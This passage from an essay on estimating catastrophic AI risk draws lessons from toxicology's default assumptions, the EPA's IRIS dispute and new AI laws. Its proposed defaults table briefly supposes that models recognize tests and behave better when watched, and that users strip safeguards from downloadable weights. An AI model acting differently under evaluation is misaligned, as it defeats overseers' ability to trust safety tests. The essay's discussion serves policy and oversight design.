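The FBI's total for 2026 will show whether these forecasts were roughly right, but probably not whether AI was responsible. Losses have been growing by about 27% a year, and if that continues, by 2031 they will exceed even the experts' median for rapid progress. A tenfold rise would be unmistakable, but the $67.9 billion that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attributes to public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add only 14% to its worldwide baseline, about half of one year's growth at the FBI's rate. SaferAI's proposed check would therefore detect very large errors but miss most others.

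Incident records could help separate AI's contribution from other causes. Jackson and colleagues point out, however, that databases of software flaws currently don't typically record whether AI was involved, and that companies have reasons to report their successes and not their failures. Researchers will also run short of attacks made without AI to use as a baseline. Trials with people can check the estimates for individual steps, but nobody can check the whole chain leading to a catastrophe unless the catastrophe happens. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much a risk model's estimate changes when its inputs change. This can show that an estimate is fragile, but a stable estimate may still be wrong.

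Another option is to score the forecasters. The Brier score is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by the end of November, which gives that forecast a score of 0.90. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although they do well in other fields.

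Scores are much less informative for rare events. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, a forecast of 0.5% will get a Brier score of 0.000025 and a forecast of 5% will get 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, although one forecast is ten times the other. Researchers can judge such forecasts only indirectly, from how well the same people or systems do on questions with quicker answers.

### Forecasting the risk directly

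A forecaster can also skip the capability-harm curve and estimate the probability of harm directly. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models do this every week. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of four leading models' estimates. It also covers harm from AI systems that pursue goals of their own, a risk that has no equivalent of a dose.

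The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. An AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Period | Median of four AI models | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The human figures come from a similar question asked a few months earlier. For 2050, the AI models' figures ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

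The dashboard also provides a rough version of the missing curve. Each AI model predicts the highest score any model will have in six months on a combined index of AI benchmarks, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than predicted. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their predictions, their estimates of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The human experts gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

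These factors don't necessarily measure the effect of capability. If a race between companies both speeds up progress and weakens safety precautions, fast progress will coincide with high risk even if the extra capability itself does little harm. AI models may also be bad at answering such conditional questions. According to Alexander, the models that FRI tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the institute is now preparing a better test.

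The strongest argument for the dashboard is its forecasters' record on ordinary questions. FRI reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark. But the benchmark's questions are about future events whose outcomes soon become known, so researchers can score the forecasts. They can't yet score forecasts of catastrophes, and agreement between AI models about catastrophes is weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The same range for human AI researchers was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. The models on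 FRI's dashboard can also look up such surveys, so their forecasts may partly restate the experts' opinions.

Small changes in the question can also matter more than the choice of forecaster. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a catastrophe in this survey could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. The dashboard's estimate is a 0.47% chance by 2030, but its definition of catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths.

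## Who chooses the default assumptions and the acceptable risk

Nobody can yet check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against actual outcomes, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions, such as the shape of a curve or the size of a safety factor. Toxicologists have the same problem at low doses. Since the 1980s, US agencies have dealt with it by writing down many of their assumptions in advance and by distinguishing the scientific estimate from the decision about how much risk to accept. AI has no agreed set of assumptions, and developers choose the tests, margins and thresholds for their own models.

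### Why toxicologists write down their defaults

A default is an assumption that assessors use unless they have good evidence for a different one. The straight line to zero for carcinogens and the factor of 10 for differences among people are both defaults. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) points out that a default also determines who has the burden of proof. If the default is a straight line, a company that thinks its chemical has a safe threshold must provide the evidence.

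The Red Book lists 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where an assessor may have to choose between scientifically plausible options. For example, the assessor may have to decide whether a benign tumour counts as evidence of cancer, or whether to use the best-fitting curve or its upper confidence limit. Some of these choices can change the result greatly. The National Academies committee described a study that fitted three curves to the same data on a nitrosamine, a type of carcinogen found in some cured meats. The dose estimated to give cancer to one rat in a million was 0.03 parts per billion with one curve, 0.04 with another and 2.7 with the third. The choice of method for converting animal doses into human ones could change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

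In the 1970s, federal agencies chose their default assumptions and acceptable risk levels separately. Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) describes how the agencies got very different risk estimates from the same studies. Companies and public interest groups sued, scientific advisers disagreed openly, and Congress ordered the study that became the Red Book.

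### Keeping the estimate separate from the decision

The Red Book committee distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate the harm, from risk management, in which officials weigh that estimate against costs, technology and politics. Without this distinction, an official who wanted to ban one chemical and allow another could use cautious assumptions for the first and lenient ones for the second, then present both results as science.

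Congress wanted to know whether a separate scientific body should do the assessments for all agencies. The committee advised against it because policy would still affect the choice of assumptions wherever the scientists worked, and because the scientists needed to know what decision their estimate was for. It instead recommended that agencies publish guidelines giving the default for each step and the scientific reasons for it. Committing to a method in advance makes it harder for an agency to adjust the method later to get the answer it wants. Assessors could still depart from a default when data on a particular chemical justified it.

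The EPA adopted guidelines setting default assumptions for carcinogens in 1986, the only federal agency to do so. California had published its own a year earlier. California officials expected the guidelines to reduce the time spent arguing about the same assumptions for every chemical and to help companies predict which emissions would cause concern.

The main drawback of defaults is that they can become too rigid. Critics quoted by the National Research Council complained that the EPA had never said how much evidence it would take to replace a default. They said this made defaults impossible to replace in practice and gave companies little reason to pay for the research. The chloroform case lends some support to their complaint, because the EPA kept a health goal of zero despite its own scientists' conclusions. Whoever sets a default should also state what evidence would overturn it.

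### How much risk is acceptable

Guidelines for estimating a risk don't determine how much of it people should accept. In 1958, Congress decided that people should accept no cancer risk from food additives. The Delaney Clause prohibited any additive found to cause cancer in animals, at any dose, because scientists could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen.

This rule was simple to apply, since an assessor needed only the first of the four steps. But it treated a trace of a weak carcinogen like a large amount of a strong one, and it became harder to accept as laboratories identified more carcinogens and chemists learned to detect smaller traces. The FDA invoked it against artificial sweeteners because of rat studies, but the tumours saccharin caused in rats later turned out to be irrelevant to people. A comparable rule for AI would ban any model with any dangerous capability, regardless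 of who could use it, and that would include every frontier model.

For other carcinogens, the courts pushed agencies towards quantifying risk. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the government had set it as low as technology allowed without first showing that the existing risk was significant. In 1987 an appeals court told the EPA that, when setting limits for hazardous air pollutants, it must first decide what risk was acceptable, without considering whether industry could achieve it. The agency could then consider feasibility when it added a margin of safety.

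The EPA responded that it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to bring as many other people as possible to 1 in a million or below. Both numbers are useful because a small risk to many people can add up to more harm than a larger risk to a few. Suppose 500 people live beside a factory and face a risk of 1 in 10,000, while 5 million people farther away face 1 in a million. The expected number of cancers is 0.05 among the neighbours and 5 among those farther away.

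Industries and countries agree much less on the acceptable risk of accidents that kill many people at once, which are closer to the AI risks that governments worry about most. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people, which ranged from a probability of 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year, so AI policymakers have no standard limit to adopt. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

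### The dispute over IRIS

In April 2026 the EPA changed who chooses many of its assumptions. Since 1985 its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) program had carried out the first two steps, hazard identification and dose-response assessment, for hundreds of chemicals. Other EPA offices then estimated exposure and wrote the rules. According to ProPublica, the agency kept IRIS separate from those offices to protect the program's science from industry influence.

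*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026) ended this arrangement. In this memo, David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, gives the rule-writing offices responsibility for all four steps and tells them to review past decisions that relied on IRIS. He argues that choosing a safety factor or the shape of a curve is partly a policy judgement, and that the right choice depends on the law each office is applying. He also says that reconciling IRIS values with those laws has delayed new rules, and that IRIS combined so many cautious assumptions that some of its "safe" levels were unrealistic.

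Fotouhi's first argument has some support in the Red Book, which also opposed physically separating risk assessment from risk management. By 1994, some critics were citing one EPA office publishing toxicity values for the others as a prime example of harmful separation. But the Red Book recommended published guidelines to keep assessments consistent, while Fotouhi's memo lets each office make its own judgements and doesn't provide a new common set of defaults. Goldhaber's *Adios, IRIS* warns that the EPA may recreate the inconsistency that IRIS was designed to prevent.

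His main example of excessive caution is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment. Critics say the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. The value concerns the risk from additional exposure, though, and a natural substance can also cause cancer. If the value corresponds to a risk of one in a million, a straight-line relationship between dose and risk would imply that the body's own ethylene oxide gives cancer to at least 1% of people. That is high enough to justify rechecking the estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Fotouhi also says that two cautious choices, the curve and the upper confidence limit, made the value up to five times too low. Correcting for both would still leave it at least 2,000 times below the natural level, so they explain little of the gap.

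Industry groups had wanted the change. In February the president of the American Chemistry Council said it was "time to eliminate IRIS once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). Opponents include former EPA officials, who warn in the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (2026) that the change will affect how the agency deals with arsenic in water and lead in soil. ProPublica found that Fotouhi had been a lawyer for Medline, which uses ethylene oxide. The EPA replied that he has met all his ethics obligations, and that any change to a standard or permit requires public participation.

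The old assessments are still available, but EPA now warns on its *Integrated Risk Information System* (IRIS) page that the values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". Many states based their own rules on these values. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises those states to decide whether to keep the IRIS values or develop their own.

Bogen sees the memo and the 2025 executive order on radiation as examples of how "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". An agency that openly accepted a higher cancer risk would have to defend that decision. If it instead changes the method in a way that lowers the estimated risk, the same policy looks like a correction of the science.

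### Bogen's case for learning from environmental health

Bogen's comparison between AI and chemicals starts with PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company later found evidence linking the chemicals to birth defects and prostate cancer, and suppressed it. By the time public researchers caught up decades later, PFAS were in people's water and blood.

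She thinks AI policy could repeat this history because developers hold much of the evidence about their own products and understand the technical details best. Unless public-interest researchers invest in measurement methods, industry will choose them by default. She also wants more attention to harms that build up gradually. Hiring software that ranks certain candidates slightly lower every time may do as much damage as software that openly rejects them, but the damage is much harder to notice.

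Bogen also wants AI policymakers to separate risk assessment from risk management. When a developer says a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much that conclusion depends on the choice of test. If the developer had to state separately how much risk it was willing to accept, the public could debate that directly.

She concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, and the physics of radiation doesn't change, but developers keep releasing new models, and a small modification can make one much less safe. Restricting what a model may write can also restrict free expression, a problem that rarely arises with industrial chemicals. These differences are good reasons not to copy environmental rules wholesale, but they don't weaken her point about who holds the evidence. AI developers publish many of their test results, which makes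 them more open than DuPont was, but they still largely decide which tests to run.

### Can measurement become an excuse for delay?

Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, was sceptical of risk assessment as a whole. He thought it only restated political disputes in technical language, and Bogen quotes his complaint about "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". Nader feared that increasingly refined calculations would become a permanent reason not to act on harms already obvious to the people suffering them.

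Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, defended quantitative assessment as "not perfect, but it is better than nothing". He considered it the best tool for finding out how big a hazard is. But he agreed that experts must not use it as an excuse to ignore the public, because people who feel ignored will stop trusting the numbers too.

The history of air pollution regulation gives Nader some support. From 1970, US law required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Over the next 20 years the agency listed only eight pollutants and set standards for seven. The National Research Council blames much of the delay on the ambiguity of that phrase, which many people thought might require a limit of zero for every carcinogen. In 1990 Congress named 189 pollutants itself and required large sources to install the best available controls. The EPA would then assess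 the remaining risk and tighten the rules if necessary.

This sequence is a better answer to Nader than a general defence of numbers. Governments could require basic safeguards for every frontier AI model now, without waiting for estimates of harm, then use the estimates to decide where those safeguards aren't enough.

### What the new AI laws leave to developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Both laws define these risks by a level of harm, and some developers have published their own levels. The table gives New York's figures as the legislature passed them in June 2025. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

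| Source | Harm that counts as catastrophic or severe |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

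The last two rows come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's, so a developer could consider an event less than severe even though the state considers it catastrophic.

None of these levels includes a maximum acceptable probability. A 1% annual chance of $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million a year, while a one-in-a-million chance has an expected cost of $1,000. The laws mostly leave developers to decide which of these risks is tolerable. The same review found that no developer documents how it set its risk tolerance, and almost none mentions seeking outside advice or public input.

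SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. This is a little like letting a chemical company set its own exposure limit and fining it only for exceeding that limit. This arrangement also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

The EU goes further on method. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code commits them to modelling systemic risks, which means working out how their models could lead to large-scale harm. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that researchers don't agree on what qualifies. Two developers could therefore meet the same requirement with very different assumptions, as US agencies did in the 1970s.

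### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, which the legal harm levels don't do. It also has advantages over a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that it can use the same units for different dangers, so a developer can see whether it is being much stricter about hacking than about biology. Setting the threshold in advance also keeps a developer from loosening its standard after seeing the risk estimate.

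The developer can still lower the estimate. Koessler and colleagues recognize that it has an incentive to do so, and suggest asking different specialists about different steps of an attack so that none of them controls the final number. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, the researchers want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not replace them. Even when used directly, a risk threshold would be one consideration among several. Crossing it might require a developer to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, instead of automatically blocking a release.

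That seems right for now because the cybercrime estimates for vetted access, for example, are too uncertain to show whether a model is above or below a $1 billion limit. But anyone who sets a capability threshold without a risk threshold is still judging how much risk is acceptable, just without stating that judgement.

A risk threshold also has to define what it covers and what baseline it uses. A developer that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for each of ten kinds of attack would be accepting almost 1 in 1,000 overall. If each of ten developers compares its model with a world that already contains the other nine, each may find that its model adds almost no risk, even if together they have made attacks much easier. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could then use one another's recklessness to justify their own. Several existing frameworks already measure risk relative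 to competitors.

### What a set of AI defaults might contain

The Red Book's approach would be fairly easy to copy. A published set of AI defaults would list what assessors assume wherever data are missing, the reason for each assumption, and the evidence that would change it. The entries below are only illustrations.

| Gap in the evidence | Possible default | Evidence for departing from it |
|---|---|---|
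| A model fails every attempt at an attack | Use the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate, not zero | More attempts |
| Attackers may get more out of the model than testers do | Test with ten times the tokens a likely attacker could afford | Results that stop improving well below that budget |
| The model may recognize tests | Don't count good behaviour in tests as evidence of safety | Similar behaviour in records of real use |
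| Nobody has measured uplift for this model | Use the upper confidence limit from the closest earlier trial, adjusted upwards for progress since | A new trial |
| The shape of the curve is unknown | Assume that harm is proportional to assistance for common crimes | Trials with several models |
| The weights are downloadable | Assume that users can remove every safeguard | Safeguards that survive determined attempts to remove them |

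The set would also need to include the purpose of each estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model used to enforce a threshold may need cautious, upper-bound assumptions, while a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first. If every estimate used the most cautious option at every step, AI assessors would soon face the complaint about stacked assumptions that Fotouhi makes about IRIS.

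The defaults should not include the acceptable level of risk, because setting that level isn't a scientific question. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that developers should build the basic risk models and that independent evaluators should check and challenge them. The participants also thought that no organization should audit a model it had been paid to help with.

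This is more separation than the Red Book recommended. The Red Book committee was writing about public agencies, which don't earn money from the chemicals they assess, but an AI developer profits from releasing its model. Publishing the assumptions may therefore not be enough if the developer can also choose them.

AI defaults would need revising much more often than toxicology's. The EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines lasted until 2005, but an assumption about what attackers can do with a model may be wrong within months. Whoever maintains the defaults should publish each change with its date and the evidence for it. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether a default changed because of new research or because a developer wanted to release a model.
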